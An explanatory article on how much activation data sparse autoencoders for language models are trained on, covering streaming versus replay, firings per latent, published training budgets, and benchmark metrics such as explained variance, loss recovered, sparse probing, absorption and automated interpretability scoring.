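# How much data sparse autoencoders need on language model activations, and how to compare the features they learn

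## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what counts as its training data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few units taken from a long list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, have applied SAEs widely to language models since 2023. They use them because people can often say what a single SAE unit represents when they could not do so for a single neuron of the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. The SAE is trained on these vectors, called activations, rather than on the text itself.

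The best-known sparse autoencoders were trained on billions of activations. Two groups tested whether that many were necessary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cut the supply of activations by up to a hundredfold. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept the length of training fixed and varied the number of different activations used. Explaining how these experiments differ requires some definitions.

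### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron, a single coordinate of an activation, is a poor unit for finding meaning in a network because one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

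The usual explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, which is still a hypothesis. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues describe it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024) as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features with nearly perpendicular directions interfere little with each other as long as few are present at once. Each neuron would then respond to many features, so its activation alone wouldn't show which of them are present.

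Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition so that its neurons could be read directly, but they gave up. A toy case shows why. A model has one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The neuron that mixes features gives the lower loss, even without superposition. The autoencoder therefore has to separate the features after the language model is trained.

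### The network and its variants

Write x for an activation. The autoencoder has an encoder, which turns x into a longer vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

and training minimises the loss

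L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is one latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary size, which is normally much larger than the length of x. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama-3.1 8B, 8 and 32 times the length of that model's activations. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Without the second term, the network could copy its input through without separating anything. L0 is the number of latents active on one activation, averaged over many activations.

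Every latent thus has two directions. The encoder direction, its row of W_enc, determines when the latent is active. When it is active, it adds its decoder direction, its column of W_dec, to the reconstruction. These directions can differ. Neel Nanda independently replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between latents' encoder and decoder directions, which is one reason careful comparisons of two autoencoders check both.

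Most later variants change how the network decides which latents are active:

- ReLU autoencoders use the formulas above, and L0 comes out as a by-product of λ.
- TopK autoencoders keep the k largest entries for each activation, set the rest to zero and drop the penalty term.
- BatchTopK autoencoders keep the k × B largest entries over a batch of B activations, so that k is an average and a complicated token can have more than a simple one.
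- JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold below which an entry counts as zero, and penalise the number of active latents instead of their size.
- Matryoshka autoencoders arrange the latents in nested groups, and the smaller groups have to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside them.

All of them can have dead latents, which have stopped firing. A latent is commonly counted as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. They start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and add a small auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to model the remaining error. With both, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. Bricken and colleagues had instead reset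 dead latents during training to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. If training uses only 5 million activations, no latent can go 10 million tokens without firing, so a count of dead latents taken during training would be zero even if some latents never fired.

### Three quantities under one name

"Trained on 500 million tokens" can refer to at least three quantities: the number of different activation vectors used in training (unique activations), the total number used including repeats (presentations), or the amount of text the language model processed to produce them.

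The number of presentations can be much larger than the number of unique activations. In one run by Koriagin and colleagues, the optimiser processes 1.28 billion activations, but only 20 million are unique, and each is presented 64 times. Gao and colleagues report training their ReLU baselines for 8 epochs of 6.4 billion tokens, which makes 51.2 billion presentations. Presentations measure the amount of fitting. Repeating the same activations only helps the autoencoder learn features that occur among them, so the number of unique activations limits how much of the model's behaviour it can fit.

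The amount of text is the quantity that papers report least clearly. It matters because two experiments can use the same number of unique activations but draw them from very different amounts of text. For their smallest setting, Ghosh and colleagues run the language model over the text of the full 500-million-token setting and keep a random 1% of the activations, which gives 5 million. With the 1,024-token sequences they use for Gemma-2-2B, that is about ten activations from each of about 488,000 sequences. Stopping after 5 million tokens would also give 5 million unique activations, but they would come from only about 4,900 sequences, with every activation kept.

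It is unclear how many optimisation steps the smaller runs in this experiment took. Ghosh and colleagues write that they train on each selected activation once, and also that the number of steps is the same for all budgets. At their batch size of 2,048, 500 million activations fill about 244,000 steps and 5 million fill about 2,440, so both statements can be true only if the 5-million run uses batches a hundred times smaller. They emphasise single use when describing the sampling. On that reading, the 5-million run has 5 million presentations as well as 5 million unique activations, so using less data also means training less.

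### Why activations from one document are not independent

Ten activations from each of many texts are more useful than a thousand from each of a few, because neighbouring activations resemble one another. The activation at a token depends on everything earlier in the context. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected the activation at one token onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that a context of 500 tokens accounts for up to 80% of its variance. Any 500 vectors would account for some of that variance, because 500 vectors span a fair share of a space of a few thousand dimensions, so the researchers also plotted a baseline. They found much more structure in the real activations than in an artificial signal whose statistics do not change along the sequence.

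*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains the resemblance by splitting what drives a text into high-level variables, such as the speaker's intent, and local ones, and assuming that two tokens of the same sequence have nearly the same high-level part. Consistent with this, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds in trained autoencoders that after a feature fires, the signal along its direction fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), if activations are sums of feature directions, their correlation across positions measures how much more often than chance the same features recur.

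For an autoencoder, this means that a thousand activations from one rental contract provide a lot of evidence about its tokens but little more than one example of a rental contract. Survey statistics has a standard correction for clustered samples. When n observations come in clusters of m, with correlation ρ within each cluster, they estimate an average about as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent observations. If ρ is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, five million activations from full sequences of 1,024 are equivalent to about 96,000 independent ones, while five million sampled at ten per sequence are equivalent to about 3.4 million. The right ρ surely varies by feature, and it should be high for a document's topic and close to zero for a comma.

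Activations also vary with a token's position in the sequence. Lubana and colleagues estimate that the number of dimensions the activations occupy grows steadily along the sequence, and Gao and colleagues, who used contexts of only 64 tokens, found later tokens harder to reconstruct. A million activations from short snippets and a million from long documents therefore come from different distributions. Trainers shuffle activations so that a batch does not consist of one document and the network does not learn patterns from their order, which Shu and colleagues call a serious engineering problem at terabyte scale. Shuffling does not change the number of documents or the positions sampled.

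### Streaming and replay

There are two ways to supply the activations. In streaming, the language model runs while the autoencoder trains. Text goes through the frozen model, the chosen layer's activations collect in a buffer, and the trainer draws batches from the buffer as activations from new text refill it. The trainer uses each activation once and then discards it. Ghosh and colleagues use streaming. In replay, the language model runs first, the trainer stores a fixed set of activations on disk, and the autoencoder trains on that set for as many passes as the training budget allows.

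Disk space is the main obstacle to storing every activation. An activation of Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and takes 8 KiB in bf16, which uses two bytes per number, while the token it came from fits in four bytes. Storing 1.28 billion activations takes 9.54 TiB for a single layer, and researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer they want to study. A buffer of 20 million activations takes 152.6 GiB, which fits on an ordinary drive.

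Replay can also save computation. Let C_gen be the cost of producing one activation, C_SAE the cost of one activation's worth of autoencoder training, N the presentations and U the unique activations. Koriagin and colleagues give the cost of streaming relative to replay as

N(C_gen + C_SAE) / (U·C_gen + N·C_SAE)

With N at 1.28 billion and U at 20 million, this ratio is about 2 if producing an activation takes as much compute as training on it, and about 9.5 if it takes ten times as much. It approaches 64 only when training the autoencoder takes negligible compute by comparison. These figures are idealised, and Koriagin and colleagues did not time any runs. Autoencoders of several sizes and types can also share a stored buffer, so the language model runs only once for all of them. Streaming is still better where disk space is short or the text changes during training.

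### Firings per latent

None of these counts takes the size of the autoencoder into account, and 5 million activations are a different diet for a thousand latents than for a million. A more telling figure is the average number of times a latent is active in training:

firings per latent = presentations × L0 / dictionary size

For the smallest BatchTopK run of Ghosh and colleagues, with k = 80 and 16,384 latents, this gives 5,000,000 × 80 / 16,384, or about 24,400 firings per latent. With 65,536 latents and the same k, it falls to about 6,100. The type of autoencoder makes an even bigger difference. The ReLU autoencoder that Ghosh and colleagues trained with the weakest penalty, also on 5 million activations and with 16,384 latents, ends up with about 1,400 active latents per activation. If that figure held throughout training, each latent would have fired about 427,000 times on average. Two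 autoencoders trained on the same number of activations can therefore differ more than seventeenfold in how often the average latent learns from an example.

When training replays activations, the average number of times a latent fires should also be calculated from unique activations instead of presentations. The run with 20 million activations and 64 passes has k = 32 and about 16,000 latents. Its average latent fires about 2.5 million times, but on only about 39,000 different activations.

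The average also overstates how often a typical latent fires. In the autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, a handful of latents were active on 20% to 40% of tokens, and the logarithm of firing frequency roughly followed a bell curve across the dictionary. A minority of frequently active latents pulls the mean far above the median in such a distribution. If we assume, again for illustration, that one standard deviation of the bell curve is a factor of ten, the mean is about 14 times the median. An average of 24,400 firings then implies a median of about 1,700, and roughly one latent in forty fires fewer than 20 times in the whole run. Nanda's replication had an even heavier tail of rare latents, with more than half firing on fewer than one activation in 10,000, or fewer than 500 times each over 5 million presentations. He also found that nearly all of these rare latents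 had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret, so a latent that rarely fires does not always represent a rare concept.

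## How much data have language-model autoencoders been trained on?

Published autoencoders have been trained on between about 49 million and 40 billion presentations, a factor of roughly 800. The number of presentations per latent varies far more, from fewer than 50 to several million, because teams that trained wider dictionaries rarely increased the total number of presentations in proportion.

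Autoencoders have been trained on billions of language-model activations since 2023. That year, Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of text and ran it over 40 million passages. They kept 250 activations per passage from the layer's feed-forward part (the MLP), 10 billion in all, and trained each autoencoder on just over 8 billion of them. They used the same amount of data for dictionaries of 512 latents and of 131,072. Around the same time, Huben and colleagues also took activations from attention sublayers and from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Most later work uses the residual stream.

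In 2024, researchers began training sparse autoencoders on commercial models. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders with 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Two open suites appeared the same year. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) contains 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1 8B.

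Some later runs used about a hundred times less data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained its medical-text autoencoders on 49 million tokens at every width, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained its BatchTopK baselines on 50 million.

| Source | Model and site | Latents | Type and L0 | Presentations | Presentations per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
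| Bricken and colleagues, main run | One-layer transformer, MLP | 4,096 | ReLU, L0 depends on the penalty | 8.2 billion | 2,000,000 |
| Bricken and colleagues, widest | Same | 131,072 | Same | 8.2 billion | 62,500 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, residual stream, 5/6 of the way up | 16 million | TopK, fixed | 40 billion | 2,500 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, narrowest | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer | 16,384 | JumpReLU, several levels | 4 billion | 244,000 |
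| Lieberum and colleagues, middle | Gemma 2 9B, every layer | 131,072 | Same | 8 billion | 61,000 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, widest | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers each | 1,048,576 | Same | 16 billion | 15,300 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, every layer | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK, 50 | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon*, narrowest | Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, layer 20 | 16,384 | JumpReLU, target from 20 | 49 million | 3,000 |
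| *Resurrecting the Salmon*, widest | Same | 1,048,576 | JumpReLU, target up to about 650 | 49 million | 47 |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, narrowest baseline | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 16,384 | BatchTopK, average fixed | 50 million | 3,100 |

Multiplying the last column by L0 gives firings per latent, which can change the ranking considerably. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, the widest dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the narrowest and was trained on the same 49 million tokens, so it had 1/64 as many presentations per latent. But the target L0 rose with the width. If the target was 20 for the narrowest and about 650 for the widest, the average latent in the widest fired about half as often as in the narrowest (about 30,000 times versus 60,000).

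Dead latents also distort the column. Counting only live latents raises the figure for the GPT-4 autoencoder slightly, from 2,500 to about 2,700, but would nearly triple the figure for Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues never used an activation twice, so the number of presentations in their runs is also the number of unique activations. They considered this important for good results and listed repeated passes over the same data among the causes of dead latents. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations on disk, which would have made replay easy, but each training job tracked the batches it had processed and went back only for those it had missed. Koriagin and colleagues, by contrast, made 64 passes over one stored set.

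### Why the teams chose these budgets

Bricken and colleagues wanted a lot of data so that their autoencoder could find rare features. They assumed that a language model's features differ widely in how often they occur, and that an autoencoder has more trouble finding the rarer ones. A feature present on one token in a million appears about 8,200 times in 8.2 billion activations and about five times in 5 million. This reasoning doesn't lead to 8 billion in particular, and they left open how the necessary amount changes with the size of the model. They worried that an autoencoder for a large model might need a substantial fraction of the model's own training text, and that training it could cost more than training the model had.

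Gao and colleagues come closest to deriving a budget. They considered two ways of setting one:

- Train to the lowest reconstruction error that a given amount of compute can buy, whether or not the autoencoder has converged. Developers of language models choose their budgets this way.
- Train until the error stops falling, within some tolerance, whatever it costs.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" calls the compute-based rule "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. The rule judges training by error, which suits language models because developers want their predictions, but users of an autoencoder want its latents. Comparing errors across dictionary widths is also unfair, because a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily. The paper recommends stopping somewhere between the compute-based budget and the budget for convergence. The convergence budget grew roughly as the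 dictionary size to the power 0.6, which is part of why a 16-million-latent run can have so few presentations per latent. Many of the GPT-4 features still responded to more than one thing, and the paper suggests that better techniques, more latents and more training tokens might fix this.

Lieberum and colleagues do not explain their token totals where they describe the training. They used 4 billion tokens for 16,384 latents, 8 billion for every width from 32,768 to 524,288, and 16 billion for about a million. This looks more like a rule of thumb than a fitted law, since the number of tokens per latent falls sixteenfold across the widths trained on 8 billion. Compute was plainly not scarce, as the project used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. It also used about 20 pebibytes of disk. Storing activations probably made large budgets easier to accept. Eight billion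 activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take about 100 tebibytes, but the team calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than recomputing them for another autoencoder.

He et al. describe a smaller set-up, meant for academic groups, in which a single A100 graphics processor can train an autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter model by streaming activations. They don't state how many activations a run used, but they estimate that saving the activations in advance would take about 2 terabytes. At their figure of 8 kilobytes per activation, that is room for about 244 million. If the estimate refers to one complete run, that run used less than a tenth as many activations as any in *Gemma Scope*, but the estimate may equally refer to a rolling buffer.

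McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained autoencoders on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with 16,000 to a million latents and target L0 values between 10 and 150. They give no token total, but they write that they largely kept the method of the first *Gemma Scope* and discuss in detail only what they changed, so the data budgets were probably the same. For the chat models, they took the finished base-model autoencoders and trained them further on conversations, so counting only the conversation data would understate how much data those autoencoders were trained on.

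Some training recipes assume a large data budget. *Gemma Scope* raised the sparsity penalty gradually at the start of training, over 10,000 steps in the 2024 release and 50,000 in the 2025 release. At 4,096 activations per step, the shorter ramp takes 41 million activations and the longer one takes 205 million, four times the budget of the 50-million-token runs. Cutting the data to that size without shortening the ramp leaves little or no training at the final penalty. *Resurrecting the Salmon* uses a shorter ramp of 5,000 steps with 2,048 activations each, which still covers about a fifth of its training.

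SAEBench, a public benchmark for comparing types of autoencoder, uses 500 million tokens, which falls between these extremes. Ghosh and colleagues use the same amount for their largest setting. With 16,384 latents, this gives about 30,500 presentations per latent, an eighth of what *Gemma Scope* used at that width. Ghosh and colleagues reduce this already moderate amount a hundredfold, so their smallest setting has one eight-hundredth of the data used to train *Gemma Scope* autoencoders of the same size.

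### What Bricken and colleagues saw when they added data

People who say that autoencoders need a great deal of data usually cite a short remark by Bricken and colleagues, who wrote that "scale really matters" and found that training on more data made the features "subjectively 'sharper'" and easier to interpret. They gave no measurement to support this. Their contributions list credits two team members with characterising the importance of dataset scale, so they presumably ran some experiments, but readers can't tell how much data the comparison runs used or how large the difference was.

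The researchers said they had looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does for an ordinary network, but had found nothing satisfactory. So they inspected features by hand and checked the reconstruction error and how often the latents fired. Their description of features as "sharper" is a subjective judgement. It carries some weight because they had looked at thousands of features, but knowing what they hoped to see may have biased them.

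Their set-up also can't separate the effect of more data from that of more training. They never reused an activation, so a run with twice the data had twice the optimisation steps. Some of their other observations suggest that the steps alone had an effect. Lower learning rates gave a lower loss and more features that looked real, provided that training went on long enough. Longer training also killed more of a group of latents that fire extremely rarely (around once in 10 million tokens in one run), almost none of which were interpretable. Losing many of these latents would make a dictionary look better on inspection even if no individual feature had improved. By contrast, their advice against repeating data suggests that fresh activations themselves help, but they give no figures for that either.

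### Why a budget is not a requirement

A successful run shows that its data budget was enough for whatever the team checked afterwards, but not whether a tenth of the data would have been enough. Comparing the rows of the table can't settle this, because almost everything differs between them. The main run of Bricken and colleagues had 800 times as many presentations per latent as the GPT-4 run of Gao and colleagues. But Bricken and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder with a penalty on 512 neurons in a one-layer model, while Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream of one of the most capable models of its day. Some of the GPT-4 features still mixed meanings, which could be due to too little data, too few latents, the 64-token contexts, or the difficulty of the model.

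The training method affects how much latents learn from the same nominal data budget. He et al. trained TopK autoencoders with and without a schedule that starts with thousands of active latents and lowers the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. With the schedule, almost all latents were active throughout. Without it, the latents did not start activating until about a third of the way through. Both versions ended at the same reconstruction error, but the latents that started activating late had learned quite different amounts from the same number of presentations per latent.

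Differences in the amount of training data also complicate comparisons between published autoencoders. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* evaluates its autoencoders, trained on 50 million tokens, alongside those of *Gemma Scope*, trained on 80 to 320 times as many. Any difference in score between the two groups could come from the method, the amount of data, or both. The researchers also rescaled the activations before training, using statistics computed from 500 million tokens, which the 50 million figure doesn't reflect.

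Of the work in the table, *Gemma Scope* comes closest to a controlled series. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders of seven widths on the same layer of the same model. They used the same amount of training data for the widths in the middle of the range but different amounts at both ends, and jobs that ran at different speeds did not necessarily see the same activations in the same order. To measure how much worse their autoencoders would have been with less data, someone would have to hold the model, layer, width and L0 fixed and change only the amount of data.

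## How is the quality of the learned features measured?

Researchers measure the quality of an autoencoder's features indirectly, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight indirect measures in one benchmark and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Some of the measures test reconstruction, some test whether people could understand single latents, and others test whether each concept has its own latents. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score, since they differ in scale and noise, and users want different things from an autoencoder. All eight apply to one autoencoder at a time, so they can't show whether two autoencoders learned the same features.

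### Explained variance

The simplest measure is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over held-out activations. Its size depends on the scale of the model's activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error they would get by always guessing the average activation. Explained variance is one minus that ratio:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E is the average over activations. If the average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 100 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 15, explained variance is 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean.

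Comparing explained variance only makes sense between autoencoders with a similar L0. Karvonen and colleagues include a principal component analysis baseline that reconstructs every activation perfectly when it uses all its components, but nearly all of them are active all the time. Perfect reconstruction is also possible at the opposite extreme, where it is just as useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate latent for every possible activation.

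An autoencoder with a low L0 can explain most of the variance in activations while learning almost none of the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose features they knew. They made each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained four types of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. The TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of the features.

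In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred about once in 300,000 activations and the most common about once in 16. All four types of autoencoder now reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Explained variance therefore didn't reflect a roughly fivefold difference in the number of features recovered. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, which real ones surely don't, though Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder.

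### Loss recovered

A small error in an activation can matter a great deal if it falls on something the language model needs for its next prediction. To measure this, researchers run the model on text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and record the cross-entropy loss of the model's next-token predictions. They compare it with the loss of the intact model and with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

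loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Loss recovered is (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the intact model's loss, H* is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the original activations, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. If H_orig is 2.0, H* is 2.5 and H₀ is 12.0, loss recovered is (2.5 − 12.0) / (2.0 − 12.0), or 95%.

Even a poor reconstruction scores well on loss recovered, because the score is relative to H₀, and zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that H₀ is very high. Gao and colleagues report a loss recovered of 98.2% for their 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4. They also calculated that training a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstructions would take 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

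Both figures measure the same increase in loss. Suppose, for illustration, that zeroing the activations raises the loss by 10 units per token. The missing 1.8% is then 0.18 units per token. That is small next to 10, but language models improve so slowly with more computation that closing the gap can take ten times as much training compute.

For this reason the distance from 100% is more informative than the score. A one-point rise from 98% to 99%, for example, halves the damage. The same score can also mean different amounts of damage in different models or layers, because H₀ varies between them.

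Loss recovered is an average over tokens, so rare features hardly affect it. Karvonen and colleagues compute it on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens probably won't occur in that sample.

Autoencoders that do well on loss recovered don't always do well on other measures. In the benchmark's results for autoencoders with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK ones with the same L0, but in the usual range of L0 the Matryoshka ones did best on five of the eight measures, including the two described next.

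### Sparse probing and absorption

Sparse probing tests whether an autoencoder has latents for concepts that researchers choose in advance. To test for French, they collect passages in French and in other languages and average each latent's activation over each passage. They pick the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups and train a logistic regression (a simple yes-or-no classifier) on those k averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new passages. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 such tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. They mostly report k = 1, where a high score means a single latent tracks the concept.

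Gao and colleagues use a variant with 61 tasks. For each task, they fit a classifier to every latent separately and keep the lowest loss. They concede that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The method also tests very few features. At k = 1, a dictionary of 65,000 latents needs at most 35 good ones to get a perfect score on 35 tasks, and French text and nurses' biographies are common enough that they should appear early in an autoencoder's training. This may partly explain why many of the benchmark's measures reached most of their final value after a tenth of the training.

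Sparse probing scores are also noisy and close together. Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, measured the noise in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running each metric five times with different random seeds on the same *Gemma Scope* autoencoder. If two autoencoders are each evaluated once, their scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five runs for the difference to be statistically reliable. For sparse probing with k = 1, this threshold was 0.035. It fell to 0.004 with sae-probes, an expanded version with 113 datasets.

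Reducing a metric's noise doesn't solve the problem of scores clustering near its maximum. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic activations with known features and scored how closely their decoder directions matched those features, on a scale up to 1. The match scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, but with k = 16 nearly all the autoencoders had a probing accuracy above 0.99 on single features.

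Probing accuracy can hide a failure called absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the training objective favours few active latents, and the "short" latent can also add the first-letter information to the reconstruction. The autoencoder therefore leaves the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. As a result, that latent would detect, say, 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

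Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption in these steps:

1. They train a supervised classifier for each first letter on the model's activations. Its direction, p, serves as the true direction of the letter.
2. They use sparse probing to find the main latent for the letter. They add further latents as long as each raises the classifier's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, because an autoencoder may reasonably split a letter between, for example, capitals and lower case.
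3. On each test word that the supervised classifier gets right, they check whether the main latents write less along p than the activation contains, and whether other latents make up for it.
4. If so, the word's absorption score is the share that comes from the other latents. If the main latents contribute 2 along p and the others 6, it is 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. Otherwise it is 0.

They average the result over all words that the classifier gets right and report one minus the average, so that higher is better.

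The measure covers only first letters and requires a language model that represents spelling. With the benchmark's settings, any other active latent that points even slightly towards p counts as absorbing, so the score includes some accidental overlap. Absorption also lowers the training loss, so an autoencoder that fits its data better may not have less of it, and a worse absorption score after more training doesn't necessarily mean that training went wrong.

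### Automated interpretability

Most latents in a dictionary correspond to no concept that anyone has labelled. To assess these, researchers ask a language model to read passages on which a latent is active and write a short description. They then give a language model the description and new text, and check how well it predicts where the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways of doing this:

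- In simulation scoring, the judge predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. This is expensive.
- In detection scoring, the judge picks out the passages that contain a token on which the latent is active.
- In fuzzing, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the judge decides in which of them the marks are on the right tokens.

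Gao and colleagues use a latent found by researchers at OpenAI to show how an overly broad description can score well. The latent is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" got a high score. This description has perfect recall, meaning that it covers every case in which the latent is active. Its precision is poor because the latent is inactive on most other uses of "stop".

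This could happen in detection scoring as well. For each latent, the benchmark's test set has 14 passages: two where the latent is most active, two drawn in proportion to its activation, and ten at random. Few random 128-token passages contain "stop", so a judge with the overly broad description would probably classify all 14 correctly. Only passages such as "the bus stop" would expose the mistake, and the test set includes them only by chance. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

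They found precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they described latents with short patterns of words and wildcards, which take little compute to check on large amounts of text. For one latent, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was almost always right but covered only slightly more than half the cases. For another, both figures were about 0.05. But such patterns can't express a meaning, so a low score may only show that the feature is abstract.

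The mix of passages also affects the score. In the benchmark's test, a judge that always answered "not active" would get 10 out of 14, or 71%, as long as none of the random passages activated the latent. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 passages of each kind, so the same judge would get 50%. A score of 0.80 is therefore far less impressive on the benchmark's test than on theirs. Half of the benchmark's active passages are the ones that activate the latent most strongly, and the rest are skewed towards strong activations. The score therefore depends little on weak activations, which a simple description often fails to explain.

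Researchers also have to choose which latents to test. Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 that aren't dead, Korznikov and colleagues 200, and Heap and colleagues 100. In Chanin's repeated runs with 1,000 latents, the score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Testing the same latents in every run halved the standard deviation on that autoencoder but made little difference on three others, so some of the noise comes from the judge. With 200 latents in a different set-up, the standard deviation was 0.010, and by Chanin's formula two scores would have to be about 0.04 apart for the difference to be reliable.

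Leaving out dead latents makes sense for judging whether the typical live latent is readable, but an autoencoder with 1,000 good latents and 64,000 dead ones can then score as well as one with 65,000 good latents. The benchmark also collects its passages from only 2 million tokens. A latent that is active on one token in a million would appear about twice, too rarely to write and test a description of it.

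### Editing the latents

Four of the benchmark's measures test the effect of changing the values of latents. They are closer to what people want to do with an autoencoder, such as removing a bias from a classifier or a piece of knowledge from a model.

RAVEL tests whether editing an autoencoder's latents can change one fact the language model gives about an entity without changing the others. For example, Karvonen and colleagues encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the autoencoder and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of the rates at which edits change the chosen fact and preserve the others. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87, compared with about 0.70 for two *Gemma Scope* autoencoders that Chanin tested. The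 measure has little noise, but it covers only cities and Nobel Prize winners, and the mask is trained on 7,000 labelled examples, which a user who doesn't yet know what to look for wouldn't have.

The unlearning measure tests how well an autoencoder can be used to remove knowledge from a language model. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that are often active on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and set them to a negative value whenever they become active. They try 16 combinations of settings, discard those that lower accuracy on unrelated questions (history, geography, computer science and human aging) below 99%, and report the lowest accuracy on biology questions among the rest. Taking the best of 16 results favors the autoencoder. The measure also requires a language model that can already answer the questions, and Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only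 one of the available test sets. In the last layers they tested in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, scores were near zero for every dictionary size, so the choice of layer matters more than the quality of the dictionary.

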